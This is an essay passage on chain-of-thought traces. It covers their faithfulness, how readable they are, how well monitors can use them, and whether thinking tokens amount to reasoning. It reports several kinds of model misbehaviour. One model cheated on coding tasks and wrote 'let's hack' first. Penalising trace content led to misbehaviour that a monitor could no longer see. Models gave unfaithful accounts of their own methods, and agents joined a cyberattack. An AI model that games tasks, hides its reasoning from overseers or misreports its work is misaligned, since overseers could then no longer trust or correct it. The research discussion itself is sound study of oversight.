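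In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One pathway in the network estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit from the final digits, 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the usual school method, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and then add the tens.

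The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add in whatever way helped it predict the next token. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly said they chose stockings for the knit. Both explanations are plausible accounts of how someone might do the task.

The case gives strong reason to doubt a model's later account of a calculation it did in one pass, but much weaker reason to doubt a trace. If Claude had first written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1", later passes could have used those words, and carrying the 1 might have been part of how it got to 95. The trace still wouldn't have shown how Claude added 6 and 9.

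### Right answers from invalid working

A teacher can mark a pupil's working separately from the answer. Doing this automatically for a model's trace is hard because ordinary language is flexible, but it is possible if a program generates every problem and lists the exact steps it requires.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used problems of this kind. In one of them, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The model has to work out how many organs the marsh contains. All the arithmetic wraps round at 23, so 21 + 18 is 16. The correct working is:

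1. Each manatee has 18 ilea.
2. Each marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees.
3. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands.
4. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 16 organs.
5. Each marsh has 21 × 16 = 14 organs.

A checking program tests whether each step uses the right earlier quantities and does the arithmetic correctly. A model might calculate the organs per manatee by adding the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. It would still get the correct answer of 16, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands, but the program would mark the trace as invalid.

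Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model on problems with up to 15 operations, always with valid traces. On new problems with 15 operations, it got 98.8 per cent right, and 0.5 per cent of its correct answers came with invalid traces. On problems with 23 operations, its accuracy fell to 58 per cent, and 31.6 per cent of its correct answers (750 of 2,376) came with invalid traces.

A reader would have noticed something wrong with 352 of the 750, which were so garbled that the program couldn't parse them. Another 384 looked fine by themselves, and a reader could find the error, usually a step that used the wrong quantity, only by comparing them with the problem. Some of these errors are as harmless as the one about the manatees, and a few answers were probably lucky, because always answering zero gets about 15 per cent of these problems right. The model is also tiny by current standards.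 Still, someone who had checked its traces only on problems of familiar length would have had good reason to believe, wrongly, that they could be trusted on longer ones.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with mazes. Small models were trained to write out each move of a standard search algorithm before giving a path through the maze. One of them found a correct path in 67.8 per cent of new mazes of familiar difficulty, and 87.9 per cent of those paths came with a valid trace. On the hardest mazes, it found a correct path 16.2 per cent of the time, and 51.8 per cent of those paths came with a valid trace.

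An invalid trace shows that the model didn't reach its answer by correctly following the steps it wrote, though, as Puduppully and colleagues point out, the model may still have had a good way of reaching it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues distinguish a derivation that presents *a* path to the answer from one that presents *the* path the model took. Checking every line of a trace can show only that it presents a path to the answer, so even a valid trace doesn't prove that the model followed it.

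### Traces that belong to other problems

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models on data that paired each maze with its correct path but with the search trace of a different maze, chosen at random. Kambhampati's comparison of thinking tokens to mumbling is based on this experiment.

On mazes like those in its training set, a model trained with no traces found 10.0 per cent of the paths, a model trained on correct traces found 79.9 per cent, and a model trained on swapped traces found 83.3 per cent. With another type of maze, a model trained on swapped traces found 89.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for one trained on correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern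 in their training data rather than from what the traces mean.

Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, also tried swapping traces in their arithmetic problems, where it didn't help. The table shows the percentage of answers each model got right.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
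| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

The paper describes the swapped traces as "pure ritual", and the comparison with no traces supports this. The model could solve the short problems without a trace, and swapped traces didn't help it with the long ones. Correct traces helped enormously with the long problems, so the content clearly mattered there.

Swapped traces may work like the rows of dots, which help a network with a search it can partly do in parallel but not with a long chain of sums. Whatever the reason, the maze result doesn't carry over to every kind of problem. Most of the models tested had also never learned any language except maze notation, although Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after retraining an existing language model.

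In another experiment, Puduppully's group scrambled the tokens in roughly the first 30 per cent of each trace's sentences. A model trained on these traces got 74.9 per cent of the 15-operation problems right, although the checking program rejected every trace it wrote. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and a person could have followed the ending. "Invalid" therefore covers traces that are useless to the model, traces that are useful but partly unreadable, and traces with a single error.

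### What readers think the steps are doing

A trace written in good English can also mislead people about how the model uses it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 university graduates, who each answered 50 questions about traces that two models had written for easy school problems.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The trace begins with remarks such as "let's see", restates the problem, and reaches the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion would change this sentence. The experimenters had found the answer by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and having the model write this one again. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote a sentence that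 began "So first, maybe I should find".

Participants answered 29 per cent of the questions correctly on average, when guessing would have got them 25 per cent. Nobody got more than 48 per cent. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to about 40 per cent. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8 per cent) than on Qwen-3's (20.9 per cent). Neither more time nor more experience with AI improved their scores.

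Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language in a way that is foreign to us. They may be right, but the test doesn't compare the models with human writers. If someone deleted "let me break this down" from a person's notes and asked her to carry on, she might also write a different next sentence, and readers might not predict it. The participants had to predict how a deletion would affect the next sentence, which is different from following the argument. Someone can understand why three sprints of 60 metres make 180 without knowing what prompted the writer to mention the 60 metres at that point.

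The experiment does show that a reader's impression of which sentence led to which is poor evidence of how the model got from one to the next. Finding that out requires changing the text and seeing what the model does.

### When the model needs its trace

In the experiments with hints, the model could follow a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B" without working anything out. It can take the hint into account in a single forward pass, and the trace can be about something else.

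Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that traces are much more informative when the model can't do the task without them. If a hint takes several steps to work out, the model usually has to write the intermediate results in the trace because it has nowhere else to keep them. When the researchers made hints harder to use, the models' traces showed that they had used them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a similar result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where a planted cue was harder to detect when it mainly affected the final response than when a further condition made it shape the intermediate steps.

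These results are a reason to expect traces to be least informative about easy questions and simple biases, and most informative about complicated plans.

Many people who read traces only want to know whether a model is doing something it shouldn't, which doesn't require a full account of the computation. Researchers call a trace monitorable if a reader, often another model, can use it to detect such behaviour. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and colleagues monitored a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that saw only the code caught about 60 per cent of the most common kinds of cheating, but it caught 95 per cent when it could also read the trace. The model had often written something like "let's hack" in its trace before cheating.

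A trace can therefore be very useful without being complete. But whether a monitor succeeds and whether the trace reflects the computation are separate questions, and we can't infer one from the other. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. When models looked for security flaws in code, the researchers found relevant information in the activations and showed that it influenced the result, yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common answer. When an authority's opinion swayed models on factual questions, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but the researchers could not isolate a compact mechanism responsible, despite seven different analyses of the networks.

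### How training changes the text

Writing meant for other people has to be understandable to them, but a trace that only the model will use does not, particularly if training rewards only the final answer. Quanta Magazine quotes Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, as doubting that such training encourages faithful traces.

In the maze experiments, a model trained on correct traces for one type of maze found 56.2 per cent of the paths, and 81.1 per cent of its traces were valid. After Valmeekam and colleagues trained it further with rewards for correct paths, it found 89.1 per cent of them, but only 43.4 per cent of its traces were valid. With the other type of maze, the model trained with the same rewards also found more of the paths, but its traces stayed about as valid as before, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always make traces less valid.

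In large models, the wording of the trace can drift. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a trace from OpenAI's o3 with phrases like "disclaim disclaim vantage". Some of o3's odd words seem to have a stable meaning, such as "watchers" for the people overseeing it, while others are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's models sometimes switch to Chinese in the middle of a proof. The essay compares this drift to the way Old English became unreadable to later speakers, with the difference that each generation of English speakers had to understand the one before.

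According to the essay, however, the traces of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became progressively easier to read than o3's, and those of Anthropic's and Google's models had stayed largely in plain English. Developers can evidently influence how readable a trace is.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the readability of traces without relying on impressions. The researchers showed weaker models increasingly long openings of a stronger model's trace and recorded how often they then got the answer right. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, those from the best open models scored relatively poorly on this measure. A trace may help the model that wrote it without being much use to others.

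Baker's group found that when they penalised a model for what its trace contained, the misbehaviour continued and the trace became a worse guide to the model's behaviour. This is the main argument for hiding the trace from whatever grades a model's answers. Hiding it removes the direct pressure to produce traces that score well. Some indirect pressure remains, because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, and training that changes one can change the other.

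### Reading a trace

A reader can safely treat a trace as an argument and check it. If the model writes that ten 27s are 270 and four more are 108, anyone can confirm that the total is 378, whether or not the model needed those lines or the teacher's opinion had already settled its answer. A proof can be checked in the same way. The check shows the reader that the conclusion is true, but not how the model reached it.

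The reader needs to know more about the task to infer that the model reached its answer *through* the steps in its trace. The inference is fairly good if the model usually fails without a trace, and if changing a number in the trace changes the answer accordingly. It is poor if the model does just as well without one. It also gets weaker as problems become longer or less familiar than those whose traces someone has checked.

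A hint may have swayed a model even if the trace doesn't mention it. How likely that is depends partly on how often the model mentions hints that sway it. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint swayed the model, and that the model never mentions hints that didn't. If it mentions hints that sway it 70 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 23 per cent when the trace doesn't mention the hint. If it mentions them only 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the chance falls only to about 43 per cent. A trace that does mention the hint is much better evidence that the hint swayed the model, though models also mention hints in order to reject them.

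In a trace, sentences about the problem deserve more trust than the model's descriptions of itself. A statement such as "I have checked this carefully" may be no more accurate than Claude's account of adding numbers by carrying the one.

The text that readers see may not be the model's actual trace. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. When OpenAI's model solved a well-known geometry problem in 2026, the company released a summary of the model's reasoning that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary can explain the proof very well, but it is poor evidence of what the model tried, in what order, or what its trace omitted.

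Investigators with access to the raw text can do more. Puduppully and colleagues mention a 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a large group of agents that had worked together on a cyberattack. The investigators read the agents' traces and found some recruiting others for risky experiments. They could compare such passages with the agents' messages and actions. One agent also wrote about sacrificing its own success for the good of the group. That sentence is good evidence that the idea was available to the agent in its later steps. The investigators would have to study the agent's behaviour, or change the sentence and run the agent again, to establish whether the idea was its reason for what it did next.

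## Do thinking tokens count as reasoning on the philosophical accounts?

If investigators change a sentence in an agent's trace, rerun the agent, and find that it behaves differently, they have learned that the sentence was one of the causes of the agent's behaviour. But one thought can cause another without any inference, as in the case of the spilt coffee. To say whether the agent *reasoned* from the sentence, the investigators also need an account of reasoning.

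A short trace is enough to compare the accounts. Suppose a model is asked whether 27 × 14 is more than 370. It writes that 27 × 14 is 27 × 10 plus 27 × 4, which is 270 plus 108, or 378. It then writes that 378 is more than 370, so the answer is yes. Assume that the model really used these steps, so that if someone changed 270 to 260, for instance, it would go on to write 368 and answer "no".

### What each account implies

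| Account | Is the trace reasoning? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian's taking condition | Only if the model consciously takes its premises to support "yes" | Consciousness |
| Broome's rule-governed operation on attitudes | Not conscious reasoning, as far as anyone knows, but perhaps reasoning of another kind | Consciousness first, then beliefs |
| Frankish's commitments | Perhaps, for as long as the run lasts | Beliefs and desires |
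| Munroe's monitored judgements | Perhaps, if the model monitors its confidence and acts on it | Functional organisation, unless certainty has to be felt |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions | Probably, for some steps | Functional organisation |

The word "so" before the model's answer doesn't show that the model inferred it, since an actor reciting the same lines would say "so" too. For Boghossian, the model must take the fact that 378 is more than 370 to support "yes", and answer "yes" because of that. One could try to define taking by its effects. If the model drops its answer when told that a premise is false, it seems to treat that premise as support. But Boghossian's account covers only inferences that a person makes consciously. Nobody has shown that a model is conscious, so nobody can show that the trace meets his condition. This doesn't rule out reasoning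 of a less demanding kind.

Broome's definition also mentions consciousness, but it is a definition of *conscious* reasoning. Without that condition, it still describes an operation on the contents of attitudes that follows a rule. Following a rule includes being disposed to change one's mind if a check comes out differently. A model that gets 368, recalculates and writes 378 seems to have that disposition, though perhaps not consistently, since Zhao and colleagues found that some of the checks in traces make no difference. The remaining question is whether the model has attitudes, and in particular whether it believes that 27 × 10 is 270.

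Philosophers disagree about whether thinking tokens count as reasoning. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set for a belief-like state in a model. The state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model writes. Existing methods haven't found states that meet all four. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested classifiers that other researchers had used to read truth from a model's activations, the classifiers did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. This shows the classifiers had picked up something other than truth, but it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

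Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in the other direction, from a model's answers to its beliefs and intentions. They say we can tell that a model has answered a question in the same way we can tell that a person has, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question. This inference seems hasty, because a railway announcement can answer a traveller's question without having either. The trace is better evidence of belief than the answer, because the model uses 270 as a premise and would have answered differently with 260. The model might not treat the matter the same way in another conversation, but people's judgements don't always match their standing beliefs either.

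Frankish's account also needs beliefs and desires to explain why people keep their commitments. Once a model has written "378", it usually sticks to that figure for the rest of the trace, much as a person keeps using a claim she has committed herself to. But Frankish thinks people keep commitments because they believe they have made them and want to keep them. Buckner notes in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that if a user keeps telling a language model it is wrong, it will often switch back and forth between opposite views and defend each one firmly. A person who gave up 378 whenever someone objected would hardly have committed herself to it. Buckner is describing models without much further training, and newer ones may be steadier. Frankish also calls commitments conscious attitudes, so on his full account even a steady model might not have them.

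On Munroe's account, "378" is a judgement if it feels certain enough to end the inquiry. Some models have information that could play the same role as this feeling. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models to predict, with some success, whether they knew the answer to a question. If such a signal determines whether a model accepts 378 or checks it again, the model has the monitoring that Munroe describes. The probability of the next token isn't a good substitute, because a model might give "378" a low probability just because it was about as likely to write the number in words. Munroe does say that people *experience* an utterance with certainty, but in his argument it is the monitoring that lets the utterance end the inquiry and serve as a premise.

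A bare inferential transition requires only a built-in rule that responds to structure, not consciousness or a disposition to endorse the step. The best candidate in the trace is the step that replaces "27 × 10 plus 27 × 4" with "270 plus 108", because the rule of substituting equals for equals works the same way whatever the numbers are. Getting from 27 × 4 to 108 is a worse candidate, since the model may have memorised it.

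Yiwei Wu and colleagues found something close to a rule of substitution in a small transformer. According to Millière and Buckner, Wu's team trained it on programs in which variables take their values from other variables, so if *a* is 5, *b* is *a* and *c* is *b*, then *c* is 5. Early in training, the network relied on shortcuts tied to particular contents, but it later learned to follow the chain step by step, whatever the names and values. Millière and Buckner leave open whether this is a bare inferential transition, because the network's representations may not combine as words do and the rule may not be reliable enough.

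They also report that Kim and colleagues found a general mechanism for syllogisms in language models, but that the models' knowledge of the world could override it when a conclusion followed from the premises but was false. This needn't disqualify the mechanism, since a built-in rule only has to operate when nothing interferes. People, too, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

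Buckner has defended an even less demanding account, intended to cover animals, in which a thinker can infer by recognising relevant similarities between situations, without sentence-like representations or logical rules. The model would still need general procedures that respond to structure, not just memorised responses, but the trace would probably count as reasoning.

### Reasoning in the mechanical sense

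Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, avoids most of these questions by using "reason" to mean drawing sensible conclusions "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out". He thinks language models plainly reason in this sense. To illustrate language without reasoning, he imagines asking a fluent idiot why different US states have different birds as mascots, and it replies, "Birds build nests in many states." A language model does much better, on subjects as different as physics and people's motives.

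Rothschild's main argument is that only AI systems trained on a great deal of language have been good at reasoning across many subjects, because language leaves out what doesn't matter. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. Fifteen seconds of low-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which record details like the colour of the pavement. Predicting what happens next is far easier with fewer possibilities to consider. He concludes that learning a language might likewise make some kinds of inference much easier for people, without being strictly necessary.

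This is a plausible explanation of why text is such good training material. It explains less about thinking tokens, because a model that answers in one forward pass learned from the same text as one that writes out its steps. Language might have given the model useful categories that it now applies in its activations, without needing words. Rothschild acknowledges that children already have some of these categories, such as objects and agents, before they can talk, so language may have less effect on children.

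### Whether statistics rules out reasoning

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, thinks "reasoning" is the wrong word. Common definitions describe it as thinking in a logical and systematic way, but training a model to predict text doesn't force it to be logical. Højer treats the model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes the current text *x* and gives a probability to each possible continuation *y*. Two conditions would then make a model behave logically:

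- If *t*(*x*) is a rewording of *x* that preserves its logic, then κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) differ by at most a small amount ε.
- If *y* follows from *x* by a rule such as modus ponens, then κ(*y* | *x*) is at least 1 − δ, where δ is small.

The first condition requires a model to treat "27 times 14" and "14 times 27" almost alike. Højer argues that models meet such conditions only to the extent that regularities in their training data happen to make them do so, and that they often fail. He would therefore call what they do "inference" in the statistical sense of generalising from data.

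The failures are real, but the Markov description adds little to them. It implies that the next token depends only on the current text and the model. Similarly, what any computer with limited memory does next depends only on its current state, even when it is running a program that proves theorems. A system can therefore fit the description and still follow logical rules perfectly.

The second condition is also the wrong requirement. Two different conclusions can follow from the same text by modus ponens, and a model can't give both a probability close to 1 of coming next. Good reasoners also don't state every conclusion they could draw. As for the first condition, if sensitivity to wording or content ruled out reasoning, people wouldn't count as reasoners either. People find Wason's card problem easier when it is about checking for underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers.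 Millière and Buckner cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found that content affects language models' performance in much the same ways.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. It concerns abduction, the kind of inference by which someone who comes home to a wet lawn concludes that it rained. They hold that models only imitate abduction, by producing the kind of text people write when they explain things. In their example, a model completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation, not because it has consulted any facts. Models can suggest an explanation, but they don't test it against the world.

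That is a good reason to check what a model writes. But a person who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained has made an inference, even if she stays indoors and never tests it. The model in the trace also does more than give a common continuation. When someone changes 270 to 260, it continues to 368, which is correct for the altered sum but is the wrong answer to the original question.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two general ways of arguing that a model has no mind. One is to cite surprising failures. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon then refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. But people who are able to reason can also give a familiar answer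 because a question sounds familiar. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although it was Noah who built the Ark.

The other argument is that we can explain a model's behaviour by how it works or how researchers trained it. If it is only predicting the next token, there seems to be no need to mention reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this explanation may be compatible with one that mentions reasoning. A neurologist can explain a chess move by what happened in the player's brain, and the player may still have reasoned her way to it. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical task, and a network could learn to do it by learning some logic. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to assume that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing more sophisticated.

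These replies remove an objection without showing that models do reason. Grzankowski and colleagues go further and suggest that if something behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, we should take it to have them until we find a good reason not to. They are more cautious about conscious experience, because training on people's descriptions of their feelings can fully explain why a model describes having feelings. The same kind of explanation casts doubt on parts of a trace. People often write "let me check that", so a model can write it without checking anything. Imitation is a weaker explanation for "270 plus 108 is 378" when changing one of the numbers changes the answer.

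Kambhampati's group, which concentrates on the trace itself, objects to calling thinking tokens thoughts, mainly because models trained on traces from the wrong mazes can still do well. Millière and Buckner take this objection seriously. When a person writes out a proof, each line is a key part of what she uses to write the next, and the maze results suggest that a trace needn't work that way. However, swapped traces didn't help with Puduppully and colleagues' long arithmetic problems. The maze results are a good reason not to assume that a trace is reasoning because it reads like reasoning, but they don't show that traces are never reasoning.

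### Inner speech for a larger system

Buckner thinks researchers have been asking too much of language models. A pure language model, trained only to predict text, has no lasting memories of its own, no stable goals, no senses and no imagination. He calls such models "agent smoothies" because they have learned from millions of people with different points of view. A chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but if you delete the insult from the text, no anger remains. He proposes thinking of the language model as one part of a mind, with a role like that of inner speech in people.

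In a system like Google's Inner Monologue robot, words carry information between parts that couldn't otherwise use one another's results. One module describes the scene in words, another reports whether an action succeeded, and a language model reads these reports and writes the next step. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system why its attempt had failed, the language model proposed finding a lighter block.

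Another system, Tree of Thoughts, plays a game in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The language model suggests possible first steps, an evaluation step discards those that can't lead to 24, and the process repeats. GPT-4 solved 74 per cent of the problems this way, compared with 7.3 per cent by itself. More recent reasoning models write much of this trying and discarding into their own traces, so it is less obvious that the process has to happen outside the language model.

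In some of Buckner's examples, the separation between modules is also less clear than the comparison with a mind suggests. Voyager, a system that explores the computer game Minecraft, uses the same network, GPT-4, with different instructions to plan what to do and to check whether it worked. This isn't a decisive objection, since the same human brain also does both, but it means that adding modules doesn't necessarily add an independent check.

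Buckner leaves open whether the words in such a system are steps of reasoning. He thinks that to count as steps, they may need other modules to monitor how trustworthy they are and control what happens next, and he connects this with Munroe's view. On that view, a language model alone might produce only candidates for judgements, while the larger system makes the judgements.

### Monologues about the model itself

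Comșa and Shanahan count a model's description of itself as introspection only if the description is accurate and some internal state of the model caused it in a way that accounts for its content.

In their first example, they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times. This was false, and the claim probably came from the way human writers describe their work. In the second example, they asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and use that sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and the model can't read it directly. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote, "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth," and concluded that the temperature was low because the sentence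 was plain and factual. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that the temperature was high.

Comșa and Shanahan count the second example as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the conclusion. They add that the same steps could happen in a hidden trace, which would resemble the inner monologue of a person reflecting on her own state. They accept that anyone who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion, since they don't require introspection to involve privileged access. The model in their example is in much the same position as Carruthers's shopper with the box of cereal.

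In the example, the model also makes an inference, from a premise about a sentence to a conclusion about its temperature setting, so the same accounts apply to it as to the sum. A researcher could test how the model reaches its answer by keeping the temperature low and presenting it with a wild sentence as its own. If the model answered "high", it would be relying only on the text.

### How far the comparison with inner speech goes

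A trace has origins a little like those Vygotsky proposed for inner speech. A model first learns from language people wrote for one another, and further training teaches it to write text for its own use. But a parent helping a child with a jigsaw responds to what the child has just tried, whereas hardly any of the text a model first learns from was addressed to it. Later training does give the model something like a response, by rewarding correct answers. This teaches it which traces tend to lead to correct answers, but not necessarily how to ask or answer questions as a partner in conversation would.

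Much more persists between the steps of a person's reasoning than between a model's. While she says "270", she also remembers why she is doing the sum, notices that she is tired, and keeps all her other beliefs. As a model writes, it gains only the text and the activations at earlier positions. Comșa and Shanahan point out that software could give one model's conversation to another, which would carry on as if it had been there from the start. A second model could therefore take over our trace at "270" and finish the sum, whereas nobody can take over a person's inner speech halfway through. This is a large difference, but not clearly a reason to deny that the model reasons, since people with severe amnesia can still do a short sum, and two people can do one together on a blackboard.

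Only the person herself can hear her inner speech, whereas other people can read a model's trace unless a company hides it. Nothing suggests that a model hears the words, but it receives each token back as input, so later steps can use it. On several of the human accounts, this is the main thing that hearing the words accomplishes. Langland-Hassan's problem of how an inner word could represent both a sound and a meaning hardly arises here, because a token needn't represent a sound. A model producing thinking tokens is therefore more like someone working on paper than someone with a voice in her head, so the dispute over whether notes are part of thinking applies here too.

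It is also unclear who the reasoner would be. A single forward pass is a poor candidate in our example because it produces only the next token, and the argument about 27 × 14 stretches over many passes. A pass might still contain an inference of its own, such as the unspoken step from webs to spiders to eight legs. The whole run, from question to answer, contains both the premises and the conclusion, so it is the most natural place to look for the reasoning. But a run ends after a few seconds or minutes, and we usually think of a reasoner as someone who exists before and after the reasoning.

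The third candidate is the character that the model portrays, such as a helpful assistant. Comșa and Shanahan treat the conversational agent as a single entity for the length of a response. But a character's reasoning can differ from the run's. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a careless pupil multiplies 27 by 14 and gets 368. To write it, the model may have to work out the right answer and a believable mistake. The run may therefore reason well even though the pupil reasons badly. When the model writes as an assistant, the character's reasoning usually coincides with the run's, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

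Which of the three candidates counts as the thinker matters more on some accounts than on others. A bare inferential transition could occur in one pass or across a run, and it doesn't require a lasting self. A commitment must belong to someone, and if a model's commitments belong to anyone, the assistant seems the best candidate, because training gives it fairly stable dispositions across many runs. Boghossian's condition requires a conscious thinker, and it isn't obvious which of the three could be one.

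### Consciousness and moral status

A model could reason without being conscious, if the accounts that require only functional organisation are right. People seem to make some inferences without awareness, as when they hear a door and conclude that a roommate is home. Consciousness doesn't seem to require reasoning either, since a newborn can presumably feel pain without reasoning. Comșa and Shanahan accordingly separate the thinking involved in introspection from what it is like to introspect, and make claims only about the thinking.

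Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that current language models are conscious. Some believe that consciousness depends on living bodies, while others think a machine could be conscious but that transformers lack features such as feedback loops or a global workspace, a system that makes information available to many parts of a mind at once. The second view is now harder to assess because Gurnee and colleagues have described something like a workspace in Claude. Their finding may support the view that Claude reasons with unspoken words, but it would be evidence of consciousness only if the workspace theory is true and the J-space they describe is the right kind of workspace.

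On many views, whether a being matters morally for its own sake depends on whether it can suffer or enjoy anything, and getting a sum right is no evidence that it can. Some philosophers think that having desires could be enough, but showing that the model inferred "yes" from 378 wouldn't show that it wants anything. On Boghossian's account, we would need to know whether the model is conscious before we could say that it had reasoned.
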